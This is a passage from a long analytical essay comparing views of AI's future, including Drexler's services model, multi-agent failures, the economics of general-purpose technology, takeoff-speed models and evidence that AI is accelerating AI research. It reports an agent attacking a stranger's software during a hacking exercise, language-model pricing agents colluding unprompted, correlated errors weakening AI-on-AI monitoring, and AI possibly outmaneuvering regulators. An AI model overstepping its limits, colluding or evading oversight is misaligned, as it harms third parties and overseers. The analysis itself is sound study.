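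Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. On a battlefield or in a market, the need for speed can force people to hand tactical control to machines. Strategic decisions carry higher stakes but allow more time, so leaders can take a machine's advice into account and still decide for themselves. He also argues that basic AI research needs little human supervision because its results do not act on the world directly, whereas building an application that people will want involves human guidance. He counts coordination as one more service.

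Calling coordination a service does not make it safe, so Ngo's point about the coordinator stands. Branwen's argument shows why people will want systems that act without asking, but it does not show why those systems would have the long-lasting goals that Bostrom's argument depends on. It also leaves open whether a system with a short job, such as booking a flight, will keep to its limits.

### What the systems of 2026 turned out to be

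Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after large language models had arrived. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from what he had expected. He had pictured specialised systems for specialised services, but a single general system could now translate, write code and answer medical questions. He took this as evidence that general ability makes it easier to fill narrow roles. But he accepted that the new models significantly weakened his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He thought people would probably build general agents, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable than a well-organised group of task-focused systems.

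The critics were right about what people would build. By late 2026 general models routinely work as agents, alone or in large teams, and finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says AI companies try to make their models more agent-like because customers want it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a forum post from 2023, traces Drexler's error to his neglect of foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. Its writer had taken from Drexler's report the general impression that each task would have a separate model trained from scratch.

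Drexler was more accurate on other points. Most of these agents still do limited jobs for clients. Progress comes, much as he described, from laboratories that use AI in their research and release new versions, not from a program that rewrites itself in secret. His least accurate prediction has been that a bounded task will keep a system's behaviour bounded. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in July, it was working on a hacking exercise with a clear end. Drexler could fairly reply that a service should also have bounded resources, and that the testers had left internet access on. But in that case, safety depends on the limits people place around the system, which take effort to maintain.

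It is also unclear whether many copies of one model count as a population. In the debate over *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one critic argued that millions of copies of GPT-4 were one entity in every way that mattered, because they had the same memories and nearly the same values, and showed no sign of factions. A handful of companies supplied the leading models, whereas Drexler had imagined a varied market of components. The post's defender answered that copies with different prompts behave differently, and that the copies of GPT-4 did not coordinate towards any goal. Both descriptions were accurate, since copies that never communicate cannot plot together but are still likely to miss the same errors.

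Teams of AI agents do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using three families of models and giving each arrangement the same tools and the same limit on how much text it could process. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The planning result supports Ngo's suspicion that some work is hard to divide. The financial result supports Drexler's view for work that can be divided, which includes a large part of what companies do.

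### General intelligence from many lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues apply Drexler's idea to language-model agents. They expect general intelligence to emerge from a network, which they call patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence), mainly because of cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, and these become specialised. Common protocols then let agents find one another and pass on work. The network stays sparse if connecting a new agent is expensive, but if the cost falls almost to nothing, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

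People might not notice when such a network reached general intelligence, because a test of any one agent would show nothing new. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that regularly solve problems that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Humans could also belong to the network. For example, an agent might hire a person to inspect a warehouse while the agents kept control of the objective.

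The paper reports no experiments, and part of its argument is now out of date. It noted in late 2025 that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Single models have since become much more capable, so a patchwork of systems is less necessary for general ability. The argument from cost holds up better, because using a very capable model for simple tasks such as sorting invoices is still wasteful.

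In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that a single mind will almost certainly not improve itself to godlike intelligence, because intelligence has always grown through social organisation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on discoveries they could not have made alone. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and the whole system was in that sense more intelligent than he was. AI agents can now copy themselves, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results, so Evans and colleagues expect the next rise in intelligence to involve billions of humans and even more agents.

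Their experimental evidence concerns what happens inside single models. In earlier work with other colleagues, they studied reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like an argument among several people who question and correct one another. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased this behaviour, and when the researchers strengthened the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved.

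This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but much weaker evidence that power will be spread among many parties, because the whole debate takes place in one model that one company trained and can switch off. Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of the future they expect. But its participants may be separate agents, helpers that belong to one agent, or humans pretending to be AI, as *Autoreflection* (2026) observes of a similar site where agents post research papers.

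### Failures that appear only in groups

Collusion is the best-known failure that tests of a single system miss. Economists had already shown that simple pricing programs can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models. Each model set prices for one firm and could see past prices and profits, but the models could not talk to each other. Their instructions didn't mention collusion, and a regulator would have found nothing illegal in them, yet the models soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

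Groups can also acquire a bias that their members lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) set up groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list and earned points if their names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. Whole groups settled on one name without central direction, and some names won far more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference between them at the start. A large enough minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention. The same process could determine what a population of purchasing agents treats as a normal price or an acceptable supplier.

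Errors can cascade when one agent builds on another's mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured how much different team structures multiplied errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 when agents worked in parallel and nobody checked their output. With a central coordinator it was 4.4, so even a coordinated team spread more errors than an agent working alone. Speed makes cascades harder to stop. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran out of control, as the sort of failure to expect in a business where no firm can use many human checks and stay profitable.

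Shared flaws are the hardest to see, because everything looks normal until many systems fail at once. Suppose a company uses ten AI services to check each payment, and each service misses 1% of frauds. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss the same fraud is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. Now suppose that all ten services run on one base model, and that a blind spot in this model causes every failure. Whenever one service misses a fraud, the other nine miss it too, so the chance that all ten miss it is 1%, the same as if the company used only one service.

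Real systems fall somewhere in between, but even a little sharing makes joint failure much more likely. If the shared model causes only a tenth of each service's failures, all ten will fail together about once in 1,000 payments, which is 10^17 times as often as if their failures were independent. A criminal who discovers the blind spot can also exploit it every time, in which case the 1% failure rate no longer applies.

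Shared failures do less harm than independent ones when ten services work in a chain and every one has to succeed. If each service fails 1% of the time, independent failures would spoil about 9.6% of jobs (1 − 0.99^10), while fully shared failures would spoil only 1%. Using one model throughout may therefore make a company's daily work more reliable, even though it undermines the company's safety checks.

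Buying AI models from several companies protects against shared mistakes less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models with the same maker or design made more similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will become less independent as checks on one another as they improve.

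This matters for every ecological proposal that relies on systems to watch one another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend four layers of defence and state that these will be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated. They also count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict because copies may also share the same faults. Drexler states that independent checks require diverse systems. He thinks people can prevent collusion by giving systems different knowledge and roles, making them compete to find faults in one another's proposals, and keeping the critics from remembering earlier encounters. These measures work well against systems that might conspire, but they would not remove a blind spot that came from similar training data. The company in the example would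 do better to replace one of its ten services with an ordinary accounting rule or a person who telephones the supplier.

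## How a general-purpose technology changes a society

Unlike the superintelligence and ecology perspectives, which start from what AI systems can do alone or together, the general-purpose-technology perspective starts from the people and organisations that use them. On this view, even a very capable system changes little until firms, hospitals and ministries have rearranged their work around it, and economic history suggests this can take decades.

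### Three marks and a feedback loop

The standard definition comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. A general-purpose technology is an input to many sectors, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. A better drill bit helps people who drill holes, whereas the electric motor also gave other inventors a reason to design washing machines and power tools.

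The three marks reinforce one another. When computer chips get cheaper, more industries find a use for them. Those industries invent products that need chips, such as digital cameras, and the sales help pay for the next improvement in chips. But this loop can run too slowly. A better chip also makes money for camera makers, and a popular camera also makes money for the chipmaker. Because neither side collects the full value of its inventions, both invest less than would be best for the two together. Each side also struggles to predict what the other will develop. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only at arm's length, innovation in both will be "too little, too late".

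*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff economists at the Federal Reserve, suggests that AI has all three marks. Many people use it, the models are improving rapidly, and companies are developing related products such as coding assistants and specialised chips. Someone who expects superintelligence could agree with all of this, because the definition does not specify how quickly a technology changes society. The argument that the change will be slow is based on history instead.

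### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electricity did little to raise measured productivity in American factories for nearly 40 years. The economic historian Paul David (1989) studied this delay because economists of his own time were puzzled that computers seemed to have done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts near the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. Owners arranged the machines around the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts had to turn even if only a few machines were working. Many of the first owners to buy electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. This saved little, so other owners had no strong reason to scrap equipment that still worked. In 1900, electric motors supplied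 less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery, and they did not reach half until about 1920.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, house them in lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, new ways of managing production, and workers with different training and more freedom to make decisions. Nobody knew the best arrangement beforehand, so each industry had to experiment.

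*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models this kind of history mathematically. In the model, sectors adopt the technology one after another, and each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle. Sustained growth arrives only at the end of the sequence.

Part of the delay may also be a measurement error. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape that the dip and later rise in measured productivity make on a graph. In a passage quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019), they explain that general-purpose technologies require large intangible investments that often go unmeasured. Suppose a company with 100 buyers takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its purchasing around AI. The new way of working is valuable,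 but statisticians do not count it as output. The company pays the same wages for 10% less buying, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 are buying again and do as much as 120 did before. Measured productivity rises from 90% to 120% of its original level, which overstates the improvement because part of it is a return on the previous year's uncounted investment.

The J-curve lets optimists read bad figures as a sign of good ones to come, but a company that is wasting its money on AI would show the same dip. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave Feng (2026) a rough breakdown of firms in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He said that some firms have become less productive because they have hired people to explore AI but haven't yet worked out how to use it. Most haven't adopted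 it on any scale, and perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, the average hides both the dip and the rise, but this is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

### Which countries gain most

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy will pull ahead of its rivals. Many strategists assume instead that the country that invents a technology or dominates the new industry around it will do so.

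In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to America's success in spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries, which depended more on having many ordinary mechanical engineers than on having the best scientists. A century later, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely through the rest of the economy.

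A government that accepts Ding's argument will care about technical colleges and small manufacturers at least as much as about its leading AI laboratory. The evidence comes from only a few industrial revolutions, though, and the countries differed in many other ways. The argument also assumes that rivals have years to adopt what somebody else invented. Following it would not help a country whose rival had already used AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

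### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay is the most influential recent version of the general-purpose-technology perspective. It describes four stages by which AI enters society: invention of new methods, such as large language models; innovation, the development of products that use them; adoption, a person's or firm's decision to use a product; and diffusion, the wider social process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits change.

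Invention depends on hardware, money and good ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers tend to work on whatever is popular, and that they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this limit, because they think the stages after invention would keep economic change gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

The outside world limits innovation. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on repeated practice and improvement, but this took more than two decades because every expansion of testing put people at risk. Another limit is that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. A purchasing system may have access to every contract but no record that one supplier always delivers late in August.

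Adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits. Companies released models that reason at length before answering, but nearly a year later hardly anyone was using them, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Use rose sharply in 2025, after GPT-5 began choosing the kind of model for the user. Adoption can take far longer when many parties have to agree. The newsletter's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

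Fear of errors also slows the spread of AI. Epic, which makes medical-records software, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems like this, and the rules regulators write in response, to keep AI's spread slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

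Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect AI to suddenly become able to do all valuable work. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and supervising them.

### How much people use AI at work

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor supported their case with an estimate from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. These economists surveyed about 5,000 Americans of working age in August 2024. Nearly 40% used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. In five randomised trials, the median effect of such tools was to raise productivity on a task by 25%. The calculation is then:

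gain in labour productivity = share of hours assisted × gain per assisted hour

The low estimate is 0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, and the high estimate is 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%. Bick and colleagues advised caution because the calculation assumes that results from small trials hold across the economy.

This estimate is now out of date. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, reports that 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026. It assisted 5.3% of work hours and saved 2.1%. The 5.3% figure is not directly comparable with the old range. The current data series, described in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, puts the share for the third quarter of 2024 at 4.1%, so the researchers have evidently revised their method. In that series, the share rose to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 5.3%, though the drop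 may be only noise.

The newer figures allow a calculation that doesn't need trial results. For every 100 hours people worked in August 2026, AI saved them 2.1, so the same work would otherwise have taken 102.1 hours. If people spent the saved time on equally useful work, AI had raised labour productivity by about 2.1%, more than twice the top of the 2024 range.

The same figures imply that people did 7.4 hours' worth of work in 5.3 assisted hours, a gain of about 40% per assisted hour. For late 2024, when the survey found that 1.6% of hours were saved, the gain was 39%. Models became much more capable in those two years, but the reported benefit per hour of use hardly changed. Nearly all the growth in time saved came from wider use, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

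But the survey may miss the largest gains. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, explains that respondents say how many extra hours they would have needed that week without AI, and that the highest answer is "more than 4". A programmer whose AI agents did thirty hours' work would give the same answer as a colleague who saved five. Respondents may also overstate their savings by overlooking the time they spend checking AI's output. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 21% of frequent users said they now spend more time reviewing and correcting work. It also cites ActivTrak, a monitoring company, which found that 57% of the AI users it tracked spent less than 1% of their working hours in the tools.

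Surveys disagree even on how many people use AI at work. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* gives the Census Bureau's figure as about 55%.

The most useful evidence on what holds AI back comes from comparing actual use with predicted use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick et al., Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, although a common measure of how well it suits their work predicted 61%. In contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, roughly double the prediction.

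A letter to a patient is no harder for a language model to write than most other letters. The researchers cite privacy rules and the harm errors can cause as reasons why AI is used little in jobs that involve such letters. They also suspect that workers who can decide how to do their jobs find uses for AI that nobody predicted. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions, as well as technical limits, slow the adoption of AI.

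### What has happened to output and jobs

AI has had its clearest economic effect so far through spending on data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces. But about one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment. Statisticians count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing directly to American GDP. In the simulation, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

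Furman finds a total effect of about 0.6% if he includes the rise in share prices that came with the boom and encouraged people to spend. As a result, unemployment was about 0.3 percentage points lower. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen as a share of GDP, from 16.8% in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

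These numbers look very different from one that Furman published in 2025. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that American growth would have been almost zero without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman subtracted that investment from the national accounts, whereas the newer estimate compares two versions of the whole economy. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 that range from about zero to 92%, and the disagreement is largely over imports.

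American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to early 2026. Total factor productivity is a closer measure of improvements in technology and organisation because it also accounts for how much equipment firms use. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites growth of just 0.07% in a version that also adjusts for how hard firms are working their staff and machines. Carollo and colleagues think most of the recent improvement in labour productivity began too early for generative AI to have caused it.

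Comparisons between industries are more encouraging. Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, describes research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that productivity had sped up most in the industries where workers said AI saved them the most time. The researchers compared each industry with its own pre-pandemic trend, which helps, but the industries keenest on AI may still have been the ones that were about to speed up anyway.

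Furman told Feng that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019. He expects annual labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in just over seven years at 10%.

The effects on employment also look small so far. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and think most of the change is still to come. Federal Reserve economists who surveyed managers expect movement between jobs more than mass layoffs, according to Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, a Czech summary of the research. Large firms expected to cut staff, especially in finance and highly skilled services, while smaller ones often expected slight growth. Office support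 and administrative jobs looked most exposed.

Most of these findings fit all three perspectives. Investors might build data centres because they expect steady income from software or because they expect superintelligence. Many people who fear superintelligence would also predict small average effects on output and jobs, since they expect the decisive events to happen inside a few companies, possibly before most offices have changed much. Someone who holds the ecology perspective can point out that we can learn little from average use about a market in which AI agents already do most of the trading.

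The perspectives disagree more clearly about what happens after a system becomes good enough for a job. The evidence on medical secretaries supports the general-purpose-technology perspective, because most of them did not use the technology even though it was available. The flat gain per assisted hour also supports it, but less firmly, given the limits of the survey. A sustained rise in productivity growth to 10% a year would be strong evidence against the claim that diffusion takes decades.

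### The case that AI is not like electricity

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human abilities. In 2025 the group answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that they study the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest will set the pace. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospital, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

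These figures show how quickly people will try AI, but not how much they rely on it. The 2026 survey of American workers found that health workers had not widely taken up AI for diagnosis and treatment plans, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. A doctor who occasionally asks ChatGPT to check a plan may count as a user in one survey and not in the other. The AI Futures Project fairly replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get the numbers for a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

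The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is to the comparison with electricity. It argues that AI fits into existing work much as a paralegal or a political staffer does, because AI is general and in some ways resembles a person. AI could also do some of the work of reorganisation, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. In the purchasing company, for example, an AI agent could study how the buyers work, write the software that connects old systems to new ones, draft the new procedures and train the remaining staff.

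Adopting AI also avoids one of the costs that held back electric factories. According to the survey of managers reported in Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, most firms rent AI by subscription. They therefore don't have to scrap working equipment or put up a new building. But managers at firms that had not invested in AI blamed outdated technology, unskilled staff, worries about data and doubts about what AI could do.

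The group also disputes the limit on innovation. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken decades only because those systems learned inefficiently from experience. This is a good objection to treating two decades as a natural limit, but it is less useful for explaining how a city would settle questions of insurance, liability and policing once the cars could drive.

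The AI Futures Project's forecast, however, depends on three groups of early users, not on every city or firm adopting AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies have few regulators and are skilled at using their own products. The group expects them to use AI to build superintelligence, which they could then use to overcome remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their 2025 analysis, so their evidence about hospitals and offices has little bearing on armed forces.

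Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the criticism mostly doesn't address their argument. They argue that AI's benefits and dangers arise when people put it to use, so society has many chances to shape the outcome however fast the models improve. An AI system that improves its own design would still need access to customers' data, time for clinical trials and permission from regulators. They add that many limits on AI's power should stay outside the systems themselves, so slow diffusion is partly a choice that societies have to keep making.

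This reply is a strong argument against the idea that capability automatically brings change, but a weaker one if an AI system can persuade regulators, find legal ways around them or help a competitor in a less cautious country. Institutions would still be obstacles, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to become very good at dealing with them. The dispute therefore depends on how much more capable AI could become than people who have AI tools of their own.

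Software development is an especially good place to test the argument. Programmers take up new tools quickly, much of their work exists in written form, and they can test or undo many changes at little cost. If diffusion were slow only because of sensitive records and old equipment, AI should replace programmers before most other professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor took up this case in June 2026, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, which treats coding agents as normal technology too. In July, Narayanan turned to work in general in a keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *What will be left for us to work on?*

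The "won't" in the June title is a stronger claim than slow diffusion, since a slow process can still end with no programmers. It fits the pair's earlier prediction that people will move into specifying and supervising what AI does. That prediction holds only if people remain worth paying for those tasks as AI systems also get better at them. AI companies will probably be among the first to find out whether they do, since they have both programmers and their own models.

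## How sudden the change could be

People who argue about the pace of AI are often talking about different things. The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts how quickly AI systems will improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly write about how quickly hospitals, courts and firms will change, so both could be right. The idea of a discrete takeoff obscures this difference because it combines fast growth, growth in one place and a sharp effect on the world into a single event that people could recognise and date.

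It is clearer to ask separately how fast capability grows, whether the growth happens in one project, and how soon it affects the rest of the world. The superintelligence perspective is most useful if capability grows quickly in one place and affects the world at once, because one system could then outmatch everyone else before they had time to respond. Drexler's model allows equally fast growth spread over many services and developers. Someone who holds the general-purpose-technology perspective can accept that capability may grow very fast and still deny that most workplaces will change nearly as fast.

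### Bostrom's ratio and a model of research

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expresses the speed as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

How quickly a system becomes more intelligent depends on optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort, which grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does most of the work, each improvement also adds to the effort behind the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". But if recalcitrance rises as fast as the system's abilities do, progress continues at a steady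 rate.

Nobody has a unit for either half of Bostrom's ratio, so it is hard to calculate with. A model from the economics of research is more useful here. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI, and that twice the capability means twice as much research per month. Let r be the number of times capability doubles whenever the total research effort spent so far doubles. Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast. The time for each doubling is therefore the time for the last one multiplied by

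2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long, which corresponds to constant recalcitrance. The doublings speed up if r is higher, and slow down if it is lower, even though AI is doing all the work. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Case | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 | 4.4 years |
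| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| r = 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| r = 1.5, but experiments matter as much as researchers and the supply of chips is fixed | 12, 13.5, 15.1, 17.0 | 18 years |

With r = 1.5, the intervals shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them would total only about 58 months. Nothing can double forever, so the model must fail before then, perhaps because the algorithms are already close to the best possible. Still, ten doublings are a thousandfold increase, and a fairly small difference in r determines whether they take four years or fifty.

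The last row of the table accounts for the chips needed for experiments. Researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips, and better software does not produce more chips. Suppose that doubling either the researchers or the computing power for experiments, but not both, speeds up research by a factor of √2. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so the doublings speed up only if r is above 2.

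The limit could also be stricter. If thinking cannot replace experiments, better researchers do not speed up the work at all, and with r = 1.5 the doublings take 12, 19 and 30 months. But companies keep buying chips, and better researchers may choose more informative experiments or find ways to run them on smaller models. Either would bring the result closer to the first row.

Estimates of r are too uncertain to show which row applies. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the time when AI takes over AI research, with a middle value of about 1.2. In the simple model above, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the low figure, and 0.6 times as long at the high figure. Davidson and Houlden also let r fall as software approaches its limits. They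 estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. The range for r is wide partly because companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The model assumes that AI does all the research. This was not yet true in late 2026, but AI was already helping a great deal. Inc. Russia (2026) summarises a letter that the leaders of UK AISI sent to the British prime minister on 30 November. According to the letter, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks at Anthropic in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, each researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a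 day at the start of the year. The AISI leaders added that much of this data came from the companies' internal estimates.

These figures measure how much work AI does, but not how much it speeds up research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure that effect at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

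thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. Anthropic combines many test scores into one index, and since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%. It also saw no limit in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of these limits had changed several times during the investigation, so it was not confident about this.

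This is direct evidence on how fast capability grows, though METR itself pointed out weaknesses in it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The way researchers count models can also mislead, because a company that releases models more often can appear to be improving faster. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests for acceleration with four ways of counting releases and eight possible growth curves.

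Readers cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to verify. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, but a company that wanted to seem cautious had little reason to invite a finding that it was speeding up.

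Doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling each researcher's work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the full report. To illustrate her argument with numbers, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms and post-training made each unit of compute about nine times as effective each year. Together these made training about 40 times as effective each year.

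To go twice as fast, a company has to fit two years of that growth into one, an increase of about 1,600 times (40.5²). If compute still supplies a factor of 4.5, software has to supply the remaining factor of 364 (about 9^2.7), which means improving about 2.7 times as fast as before. If experiments matter as much as researchers, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of that, about seven times. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

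Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, which matches Cotra's result surprisingly well. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, estimated a lower bound from the amount of code merged. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree.

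Cotra's calculation depends heavily on how much of the earlier progress came from larger training runs. If training compute had not grown, software would have to improve only twice as fast, and researchers would have to contribute only four times as much. METR's finding would then suggest that AI helps each researcher less dramatically, but also that a company can make a lot of progress without larger training runs.

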